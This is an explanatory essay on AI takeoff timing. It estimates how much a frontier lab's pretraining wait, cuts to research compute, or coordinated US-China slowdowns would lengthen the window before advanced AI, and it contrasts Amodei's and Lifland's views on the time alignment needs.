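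A wait can cause a delay longer than itself because it applies to every new model, and its cost rises as progress speeds up. Suppose the speed of research depends only on the best model that researchers are allowed to use. If progress becomes *g* times as fast over the course of a takeoff, a short wait *w* delays the end by about

$$\text{delay} \approx w \ln g$$

In the earlier invented example, progress became eight times as fast over a 15-month window. A 14-day wait would add about four weeks. The formula overstates the effect of longer waits, so a 60-day wait would add only about 100 days, making the window roughly 18 months long. Researchers lose fairly little while they wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

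None of these figures is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing down from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A large cut in computing power for research would do more. Kokotajlo guesses that a 90% cut would make progress about three times slower, so a one-year takeoff would last about three years. Lifland also prefers limits on research computing to rules that block a model only when its safety measures are inadequate.

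### One company or several

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next company. If it is two months ahead and pauses for six, a rival catches up after two. OpenAI had resumed work after its 2026 pause by October, before Anthropic's delay began in November, so at least one of the two was always training at full speed.

One company can still change what happens within the window. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. This may do more for safety than the two or three days of delay. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff who care about them. If other companies copied the 14-day wait, each would give up less of its position in the race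 by waiting.

How long a slowdown could last depends mainly on who takes part:

| Who slows down | What limits the delay | Rough maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its lead over the next company | A few months |
| All American companies | Their lead over Chinese companies | 6 to 12 months |
| The United States and China, with inspections | Hidden chips and the stability of the agreement | About a decade |

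The second limit may be too low, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances and would probably slow down if American companies did. Stricter export controls could also extend the American lead. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and his November essay mentions coordination with China only briefly. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. They disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. If it takes only another year or two, American companies might gain much of that time by acting together. If it takes ten years, they would use up their lead long before they finished.
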